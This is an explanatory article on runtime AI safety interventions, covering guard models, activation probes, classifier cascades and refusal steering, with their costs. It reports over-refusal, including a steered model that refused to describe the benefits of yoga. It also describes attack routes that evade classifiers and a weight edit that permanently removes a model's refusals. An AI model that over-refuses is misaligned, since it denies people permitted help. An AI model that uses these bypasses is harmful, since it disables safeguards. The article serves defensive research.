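# How finely should runtime safety interventions act inside a neural network? Precision, latency and energy

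## What can a runtime safety intervention act on?

A runtime safety intervention checks or changes a neural network's computation while the network serves a request, to prevent unsafe output without retraining. For example, a company that runs a chat service might screen each incoming message with a second, smaller model, or add a fixed list of numbers to the values inside the main model to make a refusal more likely. These interventions differ in granularity, the size of the unit they act on, which ranges from a whole request to a single number inside the network.

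A chat service for students has to refuse requests for help with chemical weapons but answer chemistry homework. Both kinds of request mention toxic gases, reaction yields and purification, so a crude safeguard would also turn away a pupil who asks why chlorine is poisonous. Engineers who look for a smaller unit of intervention hope to block the weapons requests without blocking the homework, while keeping the added delay and electricity use tolerable.

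### How a token passes through a transformer

Such a service would most likely run on a transformer, the network design behind most large language models. A transformer handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Llama-3.1-8B is a publicly released Meta model with about eight billion weights, which are numbers set during training that stay the same from one request to the next. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, 2024), it has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, and one token covers just under four characters of English text on average. The network also computes values called activations, which it works out anew for each input.

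The model first looks up a vector of 4,096 numbers for each token. This vector is the start of the residual stream, which runs through all 32 layers. Every layer has an attention block followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block, and both add their output to the stream. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write the sum for layer i as

r⁽ⁱ⁾ = r⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ + a⁽ⁱ⁾ + m⁽ⁱ⁾

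where r is the residual stream, a the attention output and m the MLP output. Since the blocks only ever add, a vector that an intervention puts into the stream at layer 12 reaches every later layer, unless some later block adds its negative and cancels it.

Attention blocks move information between tokens. Each block in Llama-3.1-8B has 32 heads that run in parallel. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) breaks the work of one head into three steps. First, the head multiplies the residual stream at each token by a matrix to get a value vector. Then it takes a weighted average of the value vectors of the current and earlier tokens. The weights, called attention scores, come from comparing a "query" vector for the current token with a "key" vector for each of those tokens. Last, an output matrix turns the average into 4,096 numbers to add to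 the residual stream. In the prompt "Balance the equation for burning methane", some head might carry information about methane forward to the final token. Each head has its own slice of the output matrix, so the block's output is the sum of the heads' contributions. An intervention can therefore shrink one head's contribution without changing those of the other 31 heads in the block.

The MLP block works on each token separately. It expands the stream's 4,096 numbers to 14,336 activations, one per neuron. The block computes each activation by multiplying the stream by the neuron's input weights and applying a non-linear function, so the neuron responds strongly to some inputs and hardly at all to others. Each activation then scales the neuron's own output vector, and the block adds the sum of the 14,336 scaled vectors to the stream. Raising one neuron's activation therefore moves the stream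 in one fixed direction.

After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream at the last token into 128,000 scores, one for each entry in the vocabulary. The service uses these scores to pick the next token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The same process produces both refusals and homework answers, which often diverge within the first few tokens.

### Units and their numbers in Llama-3.1-8B

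*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives the number of layers, and of heads and neurons per layer; the totals follow by multiplication.

| Unit | Number in the model | Size of its activation at one token |
|---|---|---|
| Layer (residual stream) | 32 | 4,096 numbers |
| Attention head | 32 × 32 = 1,024 | 128 numbers, before the output matrix |
| Residual-stream dimension | 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 | 1 number |
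| MLP neuron | 32 × 14,336 = 458,752 | 1 number |

The neuron total matches *exploring llama 3 8b mlp neurons*, a public dataset with 32 text snippets for every MLP neuron of Llama-3-8B, the preceding release. The whole request is a larger unit than any of these, and a safeguard can judge it from its text without looking inside the model. Researchers can also add units that the model lacks by using a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that rewrites an activation vector as a few active features out of many thousands. Arora and colleagues use SAEs eight times as wide as the stream, which gives 32,768 features at a single layer.

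Papers define "neuron" differently. *SafeSeek* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for finding the parts of a model on which its safety behaviour depends, uses the word for any output of a matrix multiplication followed by a non-linear function, including those inside attention blocks. The total of 458,752 uses the narrower and more common meaning, a hidden unit of an MLP block.

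A neuron and a residual-stream dimension are both single numbers, but the architecture treats them differently. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that connects to it, wouldn't change the model's behaviour, so nothing in the architecture gives dimension 2,071 a meaning of its own. Neurons can't be rotated this way because the non-linear function acts on each one separately. Arora and colleagues take this as a reason to expect meaning to line up with neurons more readily than with dimensions.

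Each layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 32 query heads but only 8 key/value heads, so four query heads share each set of keys and values. An engineer can still scale the output of one query head, but editing the weights of one key/value head affects all four query heads that share it. *Weight Patching* (2026), a study of which weights produce a behaviour, adapts its head-level edits to each model family for this reason.

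The student chat service could intervene on any of six units. For the whole request, a guard model (a separate model that sorts text into safe and unsafe) would read the message and, if it judged the message unsafe, return a standard refusal before the main model wrote anything. For a layer, the service would add a steering vector, a fixed vector associated with refusing, to the residual stream. It could also strengthen the few attention heads that contribute most to refusals of weapons requests, or turn down the neurons that respond to instructions for making toxic agents. It could shift only the dimensions of the residual stream that best separate weapons requests from homework. Or it could suppress an SAE feature, such as one for nerve agents, and leave a feature for balancing equations unchanged. Each plan assumes that the unit corresponds to the behaviour, which has to be tested.

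### Place, tokens and requests

An intervention's granularity depends on where in the network it acts, which tokens it acts at, and which requests it applies to. An engineer has to choose all three, and a method can be fine in one and coarse in another.

Choosing where to intervene means choosing both the layers and the value to use within a layer, such as the MLP output or the attention scores. *ORIGAMI* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026), which presents a system for running interventions inside a serving engine, surveys 20 published methods and describes the place of each in these terms. The two choices vary independently, so one method may change the MLP output at every layer, while another may use that output at only one.

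For the choice of tokens, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *Right Token, Right Time*, offer a compact notation. At token t, the intervention replaces the activation h with

h̃ₜ = hₜ + mₜ · α · v

where v is the direction of the push, α its strength, and mₜ a gate that is 1 if the intervention acts at this token and 0 if it does not. Eshraghi and colleagues fix α and v and vary only the gate, within a budget that caps the expected share of tokens the method may change. The notation also makes plain that strength is a separate matter from granularity, since a weak push can act everywhere and a strong one at a single token.

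An intervention's precision across units can differ from its precision across tokens, as two other methods show. *Strengthening Target-Language Features* (2026), on steering a model's performance in a given language, adds a full vector to the stream, but only at the last token of the prompt. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) edits selected single dimensions instead of the whole vector and, as Eshraghi and colleagues note, does so at every token. The second method is therefore finer in the units it edits but coarser in the tokens it covers.

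Blum and colleagues distinguish between two things that can decide which requests a safeguard acts on: a signal from the computation and a setting chosen by the operator. A trigger condition uses the signal. It might compare an activation with a stored "weapons" direction and switch the safeguard on when the two are similar enough. An operator's setting applies whatever the message contains. For example, the student service might run its safeguard for every pupil and switch it off for a licensed toxicology laboratory.

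### Reading, writing and editing weights

An intervention that reads an activation does not change the model's computation. For instance, a probe is a small classifier that takes an activation vector and returns a risk score. The score has an effect only if the service acts on it, such as by blocking the reply or passing the request to a slower, more thorough check. An intervention that writes an activation changes what later layers receive, so it can change the text directly. It can add a vector, set a neuron to zero or multiply an attention head's output by a factor.

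Some methods combine reading and writing, which Blum and colleagues call a conditional write. In their worked example, the service reads the stream at layer 12, compares it with a condition vector and, if the similarity passes a threshold, adds a refusal vector from layer 15 onwards. To do both in the same pass through the model, a method must read at an earlier layer than it writes, and the compiler in *ORIGAMI* rejects any program that breaks this rule.

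A permanent weight edit is a different kind of change from a runtime intervention, even where their effects on one request look the same. The software in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) handles the two separately. It reads activations through hooks, which are functions that run at set points in the computation and carry over easily from one model family to another. To edit weights, it needs an explicit map of each family's matrices, because their names and layouts differ.

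In simple cases, changing activations and changing weights are equivalent. Multiplying a head's output by zero at every token of every request gives the same result as setting that head's slice of the output matrix to zero. Similarly, a steering vector added at every token of every request is a constant, which an engineer could store in the model. Storing the change adds little or no computation during serving, but the operator can no longer apply it selectively. It affects homework questions and weapons requests alike, and turning it off for one user requires loading a second copy of the model.

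### Measuring the precision of control

Control precision is the degree to which an intervention changes the behaviour it targets without changing anything else. Assessing it requires three measurements, each on its own set of test prompts.

The first thing to measure is the intervention's effect on its target. For the student service, this is the drop in the share of weapons requests that receive real help. When the test prompts include deliberate attempts to get around the safeguards, researchers usually report an attack success rate, the percentage of those attempts that work. This measure isn't enough on its own, because a service that refuses every request would score zero.

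Over-refusal is the share of harmless requests that the service refuses. The informative test prompts are harmless ones that resemble forbidden requests, such as the pupil's question about chlorine. When harmful requests are rare, even a low over-refusal rate can produce far more wrong refusals than correct ones. If one request in 10,000 concerns weapons and the safeguard wrongly refuses 1% of the others, it refuses about 100 harmless requests for every weapons request it could stop.

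Loss of unrelated ability is the drop in performance on tasks that have nothing to do with the safeguard. Researchers measure it with standard tests such as MMLU (multiple-choice questions across many subjects), GSM8K (school mathematics) and HumanEval (short programming tasks), or by the fluency of the text. Yu and colleagues report general utility alongside attack success, and Eshraghi and colleagues report text quality alongside the change in behaviour. Neither pair of measurements replaces an over-refusal test. For example, GSM8K contains almost nothing that looks like a weapons request, so a model could keep its full score and still refuse many harmless chemistry questions.

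### Measuring latency and energy

Serving a request has two phases. During prefill, the model processes all the tokens of the prompt in parallel. During decoding, it produces the reply one token at a time, with a full pass through the layers for each. The engine keeps the keys and values of earlier tokens in GPU memory, in the KV cache, to avoid recomputing them. For each token, Llama-3.1-8B stores a 128-number key and a 128-number value for each of 8 key/value heads in each of 32 layers, or 65,536 numbers in total. At two bytes per number, each token takes 128 kilobytes, and a conversation of 8,000 tokens takes about a gigabyte. An intervention that needs a lot of memory leaves less room for this cache, so the engine can handle fewer requests at once.

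Users notice two delays. Time to first token is the wait before the reply begins, and it includes prefill and any check that has to finish beforehand. Inter-token latency is the time between successive tokens after that. A reply of n tokens takes roughly

time to first token + (n − 1) × inter-token latency

A 500-token reply takes about 10.3 seconds if the first token takes 0.3 seconds and each later one takes 20 milliseconds. A 100-millisecond check on the prompt adds its delay once, while an intervention that adds one millisecond to every decoding step adds half a second in total. Averages can hide occasional long pauses, so Blum and colleagues also report the 99th percentile of inter-token latency, the value that only the slowest 1% of gaps between tokens exceed.

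Operators care at least as much about throughput, the number of tokens the system processes per second across all requests. Serving engines raise throughput by batching tokens from many users, some in prefill and some in decoding, into one large table with a row per token. They often replay the whole pass as a CUDA graph, a recorded sequence of GPU operations. An intervention meant for a single pupil's request has to change only that request's rows.

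Energy is power multiplied by time, so one watt for one second is one joule. Dividing energy by the number of tokens gives joules per token, which can be compared across systems of different speeds. The H100 GPUs on which Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model are rated at 700 watts. If one drew full power and processed 2,000 tokens per second, it would use 0.35 joules per token. An intervention that cut throughput to 1,900 tokens per second at the same power would raise this to about 0.37. Real GPUs draw less power while they wait for data or instructions, so a 5% delay need not mean 5% more energy, and a sound comparison requires measuring power as well as time. It also requires stating which hardware the meter covers, because a reading from one GPU would not include the electricity used by a guard model on a second.

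## What does filtering whole requests cost, and what can it not do?

The coarsest intervention acts on the whole request, or on the request and reply together. A classifier gives the text a risk score, and the service acts when the score passes a threshold. It can refuse before the main model has written anything, stop a reply partway through, or hand the request to a different model. None of these actions changes a value inside the main model, so a request that passes the filter gets the same answer it would have got without it. Scoring the text adds computation, and the amount depends mostly on how much of that work the filter shares with the main model.

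### Separate guard models

The most direct design is a guard model that processes each conversation independently of the main model. In *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment*, a study from Apple, Krishna, Cheng and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a guard from a copy of their main model, Qwen2.5 7B, which has about seven billion weights. Fine-tuning changed the copy's activations, so the guard couldn't reuse any of the main model's work and had to process each conversation from the start. They calculated that this doubled the number of arithmetic operations.

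A guard with 25 million weights added less than 1%. Krishna and colleagues compared it with the large guard by AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random unsafe example above a random safe one (0.5 is chance). Both guards scored 0.90 on unsafe prompts, and on unsafe replies the small guard scored 0.90 and the large one 0.91. On a test of whether a summary contains false claims, the small guard scored 0.61 and the large one 0.89. Small guards seem to work well when the danger shows in the wording, but poorly when they have to compare a text with its source.

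Another way to keep guards small is to combine several. Hassan, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Adaptable Detection of Malicious LLM Prompts via Bootstrap Aggregation*, fine-tuned nine copies of Prompt Guard 2, an 86-million-weight classifier from Meta, each on a different collection of attacks. Their system picks five of the nine at random for each prompt and averages their scores. An engineer can cover a new kind of attack by training one more copy, without retraining the others. On five datasets that none of the copies were trained on, the system missed 34% of malicious prompts and flagged 31% of harmless ones. A version with three copies, one of them chosen by a small routing model, did slightly better, at 33% and 29%. Hassan and colleagues found that this beat most of the larger guards they tested, but a student chat service with traffic like those datasets would still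 turn away nearly a third of its harmless questions.

### Classifiers that watch the reply

A prompt filter has to decide before the model has replied. A filter could check the finished reply instead, but users would have to wait for the whole text. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at Anthropic avoided that wait. They wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden content, had a language model generate training examples from it, and trained two classifiers on them. One judged the prompt. The other scored the reply at every token, estimating from the text so far whether the complete reply would be harmful, and the service stopped the reply once the score passed a threshold.

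An output classifier only works if the reply stops as soon as it is flagged. During testing, a fault in the deployment let people receive up to 128 tokens after the classifier flagged a reply, and one tester's report at first looked like a complete defeat of the safeguard.

Sharma and colleagues tested two versions of the system in different ways. They invited 405 people to attack the first version for money, and about 183 actively took part, spending an estimated 3,000 hours or more. No reported attack obtained answers to all ten target questions on weapons with even half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. But that version also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it unusable as a product. The second version used smaller classifiers and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations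 in a sample of 5,000. It blocked over 95% of automatically generated attacks, compared with 14% for the model alone. The human attackers never targeted this version, so their results apply only to the first.

Attackers later found ways to make harmful replies look harmless when read without the request. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, responded with an "exchange classifier", which judges each stretch of the reply together with the conversation that led to it. Using a model large enough to understand the conversation increased the safeguard's compute by half, so the team looked for ways to score replies with less compute.

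### Reusing the main model's work

A probe needs no second model, because it classifies activations that the main model has already computed. According to Cunningham and colleagues, a linear probe takes 2Ld operations per token, where L is the number of layers it reads and d is the width of the residual stream. For all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B, this is 2 × 32 × 4,096, or about 262,000 operations. Passing one token through the model takes about two operations per weight, or 16 billion, so the probe adds less than 0.002% to the computation.

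Training a probe to monitor a stream takes some care because the labels apply to whole exchanges, and a harmful exchange often has a harmless opening. A standard training objective would penalise the probe for scoring that opening as safe. Cunningham and colleagues therefore gave most weight to the tokens where the probe was most confident of harm. They also averaged its scores over 16 consecutive tokens so that a single high score would not end a legitimate reply.

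They then tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier human attacks, with every classifier set to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chat logs. About 1.4% of the attacks got past a probe that read every layer. It did better than a small external classifier and nearly as well as one three times that size, built from Claude Haiku 4.5. Probes that read fewer layers did worse. The probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did, which is the error a chemistry homework service would most want to avoid.

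An adapter is a larger network that shares the main model's computation in the same way. Krishna and colleagues ran a 25-million-weight adapter alongside the main model and fed it the model's activations at every layer, without changing them. This added under 1% to the computation. On the test of false claims in summaries, the adapter reached an AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.89 for the full-size guard and 0.83 for a simple linear probe. On hate speech, the adapter scored 0.98 and the probe 0.97, so the extra structure seems to help mainly with harder judgements. The adapter also beat the full-size guard on unsafe prompts and replies, though Krishna and colleagues suspect that they hadn't found the best way to train that guard.

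Probes can also run on a model other than the one they protect. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes a filter that the interpretability company built in 2025 to detect personal data in messages to an AI agent at Rakuten, a Japanese internet company. Each message goes through Llama 3.1 8B, which is used only for its activations. An SAE turns the layer 12 activations into 32,768 features, and a classifier uses them to label each token as part of a name, address, phone number or email address, or as none of these. Because the filter labels individual tokens, the service can remove an address and keep the rest of the message.

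Goodfire compared the probe with the common practice of asking a large model for labels. At similar accuracy, the probe cost about a tenth as much as GPT-5 Mini and a five-hundredth as much as Claude Opus 4.1. Llama 3.1 8B reached an F1 score (a combined measure of misses and false alarms) of 51% when asked for the labels directly, while the probe on the same model's activations reached 96%.

A probe on raw activations would cost about the same as one on SAE features, so the SAE features don't explain the saving. Their benefit was that probes trained on synthetic messages were more accurate on real ones when they used SAE features instead of raw activations. Goodfire notes that this result conflicts with most earlier research. A much smaller fine-tuned model matched the SAE probe when the test required exact boundaries for each piece of personal data, and beat it when partial overlap counted.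 The case for probes at Rakuten is therefore mostly about flexibility, because engineers can add another probe to the same activations at almost no cost.

### The cost of a cascade

A service can also save money by running an expensive classifier only on the requests that a cheap one finds suspicious. Every request pays the cost of the first stage, c₁. If the first stage passes on a share p of the traffic, that share also pays the cost of the second, c₂. The average cost per request is then

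C = c₁ + p · c₂

This is cheaper than using the second stage on everything as long as c₁ is less than (1 − p) · c₂.

Cunningham and colleagues built a cascade whose first classifier was about a third the size of the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. The formula gives C = 0.33c₂ + 0.10c₂ = 0.43c₂, a saving of slightly more than half compared with running the second classifier on all traffic. By this calculation, the first stage uses 77% of the compute, which agrees with their own estimate. They then replaced the first classifier with a probe, which made c₁ almost zero, and the share passed on fell to 5.5%. This reduced C to about 0.055c₂, nearly eight times less than before, which also matches what they report.

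When a probe screens requests first, the filter's extra computation is almost proportional to p, which the operator doesn't fully control. If students asked many more toxicology questions during exam season and p rose from 5.5% to 20%, that computation would more than triple. The average also hides the delay to individual requests, since those sent to the second stage may have to wait for a whole extra model to run.

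A cascade can also miss more attacks than its second stage would alone. If the first stage sends 95% of attacks to the second, and the second catches 95% of those, the system catches only about 90%. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set the first stage of their original cascade to flag the vast majority of known attacks. They could accept many false alarms because a flag led only to a closer check.

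The next table compares their four systems. An attack counts as a serious vulnerability if it drew detailed answers to more than five of the eight target questions on weapons.

| System | Computation (older system = 100) | Production requests refused | Serious vulnerabilities found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
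| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

The newest system adds much less computation than the older one. If the older system still added 23.7% to the computation needed for serving, as the 2025 version did, the newest would add about 0.8%. This estimate is rough because the two older systems used different classifiers.

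The other columns show smaller or less certain gains. Cunningham and colleagues compare the new refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% published in 2025, but in their own comparison the older system refused only 0.073%. The newest system also refuses slightly more than the two before it. The robustness figures are based on very few events, and with only one vulnerability found, the true rate could be several times higher. The systems also guarded different Claude models.

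### When the inputs change

A probe is useful only if it stays accurate when it moves from training examples to real traffic. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. Their probes read one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers examined only prompts, and they trained the probes on short ones because training on very long prompts cost 22 times as much.

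The simplest probe scores every token and averages the scores. It missed 14% of short attacks, but 99% of attacks that hid a harmful request in a very long prompt full of program code. It missed so many of the long attacks because a 50-token request is only one part in 18,000 of a 900,000-token prompt, so even very high scores on the request hardly change the average.

Using the highest-scoring tokens instead of the average creates the opposite problem of false alarms, because a long prompt has hundreds of thousands of chances to trigger one. One probe of this type caught every long attack but flagged 82% of harmless long prompts. The design that Kramár and colleagues selected averages the scores within windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average. It missed 3% of long attacks and flagged 1.2% of harmless long prompts, although its training data contained no long prompts.

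Other changes defeated it more often. It missed 26% of attacks that built up over several turns and 42% of attacks that another Gemini model had rewritten as stories. Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to act as a guard, missed 14% and 21%, respectively. These rates partly reflect the choice of threshold. Kramár and colleagues counted a false alarm on an ordinary prompt as ten times worse than a missed attack, because attacks are rare. A lower threshold would have caught more attacks but caused more wrong refusals.

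They also combined the probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash in a cascade with two thresholds. The probe alone classifies requests that it scores very low or very high, and the larger model classifies those in between. Sending 8% of requests to the larger model produced a lower weighted error than either classifier alone, although the margins of error overlap. Kramár and colleagues say their methods do not greatly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. Google has since deployed probes of this kind with Gemini.

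### What deployed systems do when a classifier fires

Companies now combine several of these filters. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI describes three safeguards: it trains its models to refuse, runs classifiers around them, and later searches records for misuse. With GPT-5.6, it added classifiers that read activations to detect help with cyberattacks.

Anthropic often switches a flagged request to another model instead of refusing it. According to its help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, classifiers check every request to Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 for offensive hacking, much of the biology that has both peaceful and harmful uses, attempts to copy the model, and some work on building frontier language models. The service normally reruns flagged biology and chemistry requests on Claude Opus 5, a less capable model, and sends flagged hacking requests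 to Opus 4.8. It notifies the user, labels the reply with the model that wrote it, and keeps the conversation on Opus until the user switches back.

Users can turn this off, and then a blocked request pauses the conversation. Software that calls the model directly gets only a response with a stop reason, unless its developer has set up a fallback. The classifiers also check files, search results and stored memories, so a document that a pupil uploads could trigger a switch even if the question about it is harmless.

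Falling back to Opus takes extra computation because Opus can't use the keys and values that Fable has stored for the conversation, so it has to process the whole text again before it can reply. Anthropic charges separately for the Opus reply and gives a credit for the lost cache. If a classifier stops a reply partway through, the customer also pays for the tokens already produced. For some categories, including biology, customers pay even when the classifier blocks the reply before any output. Anthropic says this rule is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards.

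### One decision for the whole answer

A filter can block an answer or let it through, but it can't change what the answer contains. Suppose a pupil asks, in one message, what nerve agents do to the body, how governments came to ban them and how factories made them. A chemistry teacher would answer the first two questions and decline the third. Blocking the message withholds two useful answers, and passing it leaves the main model to handle the third question alone. Stopping the answer partway through helps only if the model reaches the dangerous part last, and the service can't take back text the pupil has already seen. A fallback model might handle the mixed request sensibly, but the filter only selects which model replies.

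Krishna and colleagues also built adapters that go beyond filtering by changing the scores from which the model picks its next token. The combined scores are

λ · z + (1 − λ) · zₐ

where z is the main model's scores, zₐ the adapter's, and λ a number from 0 to 1. At λ = 1 the model behaves as usual, and lower values give the adapter more influence. They tried this on Zephyr-7B, a model without specific safety training, and used a classifier to switch the adapter on only for unsafe prompts. The model's score on a test of useful help with forbidden requests fell by 93%, and it kept 98% of its score on a test of ordinary conversation. Conventional safety fine-tuning achieved the same reduction but kept only 90%. The adapter and classifier together added less than 2% to the computation. A low score on the first test can also mean that the answers have simply become worse, as happened with an earlier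 adapter in the same study, so the conversation score is an essential check.

Defenders of filters can reply that an all-or-nothing decision is easy to audit. Each block is a separate event with a score, a threshold and a text that reviewers can read, so an operator can count the wrong blocks and adjust the threshold. Operators can also measure the refusal rate before any user is affected. Cunningham and colleagues got their 0.05% figure by running their newest system on live traffic for a month without letting it block anything. Since that figure includes correct refusals, the rate of wrong ones must be lower. A steering method that made every answer slightly vaguer would leave no separate errors for reviewers to count.

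Anthropic made this kind of correction to Claude Fable 5. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked because it preferred many wrong refusals to one catastrophic miss. It then rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, this cut biology fallbacks by about 85%, mostly for everyday health and education questions. Virology, toxicology and molecular design questions still go to the weaker model.

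Auditors find wrong refusals far more easily than missed attacks. A missed attack looks like any other request that passed, and if one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, a reviewer who reads 1,000 at random will usually find none. Operators therefore estimate misses by paying people to attack the system, and the result depends on who takes part. In the bounty programme for the two-stage cascade of Cunningham and colleagues, no single attack got the model to answer all the target questions in about as much detail as an unguarded model would. Experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, which work consistently across the forbidden questions in a field, but they needed considerable effort and automated tools.

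## What does steering a whole layer change besides its target?

Steering, unlike a filter, changes the computation that produces an answer. In its simplest form, it adds one vector to the residual stream at a layer or removes one direction from the stream. In Llama-3.1-8B, this edit can change all 4,096 numbers in the stream, so it also shifts anything else the model represents along an overlapping direction.

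### Computing and applying a steering vector

An engineer who wants a vector for refusal starts with two sets of prompts, one harmful and one harmless. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, used 128 of each. The engineer runs every prompt through the model and records the residual stream at one layer and one token. This is usually one of the template tokens that follow the user's message, because by then the model has read the whole request. The steering vector v is the difference between the two averages:

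v = mean harmful activation − mean harmless activation

Averaging cancels much of what is peculiar to single prompts and keeps what separates the two sets. The engineer can then add v to the activation h while the model serves a request:

h′ = h + αv

With α = 1, the edit moves the average harmless activation to where the average harmful one was, which makes a refusal more likely. A negative α pushes the model towards answering. Removal uses r instead, which is v divided by its own length so that r has length 1:

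h′ = h − (r·h)r

The dot product r·h measures how much of r the activation h contains, and the edit sets it to zero. Arditi and colleagues add v only at the layer it came from, but they remove r at every layer because later blocks could otherwise write it back into the residual stream. Both edits apply at every token.

Addition shifts every activation by the same amount, however strongly the model already tends to refuse. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) calls this a major limitation because the steering strength, α, may not by itself determine how the steered model behaves. Removal has no strength to set, but it only erases a direction, so it can't strengthen a refusal.

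### A worked example in three dimensions

Suppose the residual stream held three numbers, and the average activation was (4, 5, 2) for harmful prompts and (1, 1, 2) for harmless ones. Their difference is v = (3, 4, 0), which has length 5, and dividing by that length gives r = (0.6, 0.8, 0). A pupil's homework question produces h = (2, 1, 3), so r·h = 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.

Suppose also that the model represents "laboratory procedure" along the unit direction c = (0, 0.6, 0.8) and "school level" along (0, 0, 1). Directions r and c overlap, with a cosine of r·c = 0.48. The school-level direction is at right angles to r.

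| Edit | Activation | Refusal | Laboratory procedure | School level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1, 3) | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Add v with α = 0.5 | (3.5, 3, 3) | 4.5 | 4.2 | 3 |
| Remove r | (0.8, −0.6, 3) | 0 | 2.04 | 3 |

Adding the vector raises the refusal reading by 2.5 and the laboratory procedure reading by 2.5 × 0.48 = 1.2. Removing the direction lowers the refusal reading by 2 and the laboratory procedure reading by 2 × 0.48 = 0.96. For any concept with unit direction c, addition changes the reading by α(c·v) and removal changes it by −(r·h)(r·c), so only concepts at right angles to r keep the same reading.

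In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions have a typical cosine of 1/64, or about 0.016, so chance overlap with any one concept is small. The larger risk is overlap with concepts that tend to appear alongside the target. If the harmful prompts ask for procedures more often than the harmless ones, the difference of means will include some of the "laboratory procedure" direction as well as refusal. An engineer can match the two sets of prompts more closely or subtract the overlap with c from v, but only for concepts someone has thought to measure.

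### The refusal direction, then and now

An early method for steering a whole layer of a language model, from 2023, took the difference between the layer's activations on two prompts and added it at the first token. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) describes the version that became standard, which averages this difference over hundreds of prompt pairs to reduce noise and adds the result at every token after the prompt.

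Arditi and colleagues then applied the difference of means to refusal in 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. Removing one direction largely stopped the models from refusing 100 harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. With the direction added, a Gemma model refused to list the physical benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

Removal also works as an attack, because anyone who holds a model's weights can make it permanent by replacing each matrix W that writes to the residual stream with W − r(rᵀW). The edit needs no training and no examples of harmful answers. On 159 harmful behaviours, its attack success rate was 79% against Qwen 7B. Against Llama-2 7B, the rate was 23% with the model's default system prompt and 80% without it.

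Researchers still use both formulas. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) applies them to Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, but compares refused prompts with answered ones instead of harmful prompts with harmless ones. That choice affects what the vector means. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, cites a 2025 finding by Zhao and colleagues that models represent harmfulness and refusal along separate directions. A jailbreak, which wraps a harmful request in text meant to get past a model's refusals, can therefore suppress the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful. Also in 2025, Wollschläger and colleagues found that a cone of directions, not just one, can control refusal.

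In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed directions for 11 sets of prompts, including requests for help with crime and non-safety cases such as requests that exceed the model's abilities and questions with missing information. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were almost at right angles.

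Steering along any of the 11 directions still had nearly the same effect on how often the model refused. Joad and colleagues used 200 test prompts, half of them harmful, chosen so that the unsteered model answered half of the harmful ones and refused half of the harmless ones. As they steered more strongly, the model refused more prompts of both kinds, until it refused nearly everything. The choice of direction mostly changed how the model refused, such as whether it cited a policy or asked for clarification.

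Removing a direction separated the categories of refusal better than adding one. Without the safety direction, refusals on safety grounds collapsed, but the model still declined about 30% to 50% of the requests that were incomplete or beyond its abilities. Because adding a direction is less selective, a student chat service that added any of these refusal directions to every request should expect to block chemistry homework along with weapons requests.

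### Steering a model to refuse less

Operators may also want to steer the other way, to reduce over-refusal. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff*, steered four models towards answering harmless questions that sound dangerous and measured what else changed. They distinguish three kinds of specificity:

- General specificity means that the model keeps its fluency and its unrelated abilities, which they tested with MMLU and GSM8K.
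- Control specificity means that closely related behaviour survives. Here, the model should still refuse requests that really are harmful.
- Robust specificity means that this related behaviour also survives a change in the inputs, such as a jailbreak.

They compared five ways of finding a direction. The first took the difference of means, and the second used the weights of a linear probe trained to separate desired from undesired examples. The third trained the vector directly to make the desired replies more likely, and the fourth, ReFT-r1, combined probing with that training. The fifth, partial orthogonalisation, computed one vector for false refusals and one for true refusals, subtracted part of their overlap from the false-refusal vector, and removed the result from the activations.

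Each method learned from 256 examples, with 100 more for choosing its settings. Goyal and Daumé searched every layer and the last five token positions, and edited only the position they selected. To protect correct refusals, they also gave the first four methods examples of harmful requests followed by refusals.

The table gives their results for the difference of means, as percentages before and after steering. Llama Guard 2, a guard model from Meta, classified the replies as safe or unsafe.

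| Model | Answers to harmless prompts that sound harmful | MMLU | Safe replies to plain harmful requests | Safe replies to jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43 → 58 | 55 → 48 | 97 → 93 | 55 → 27 |
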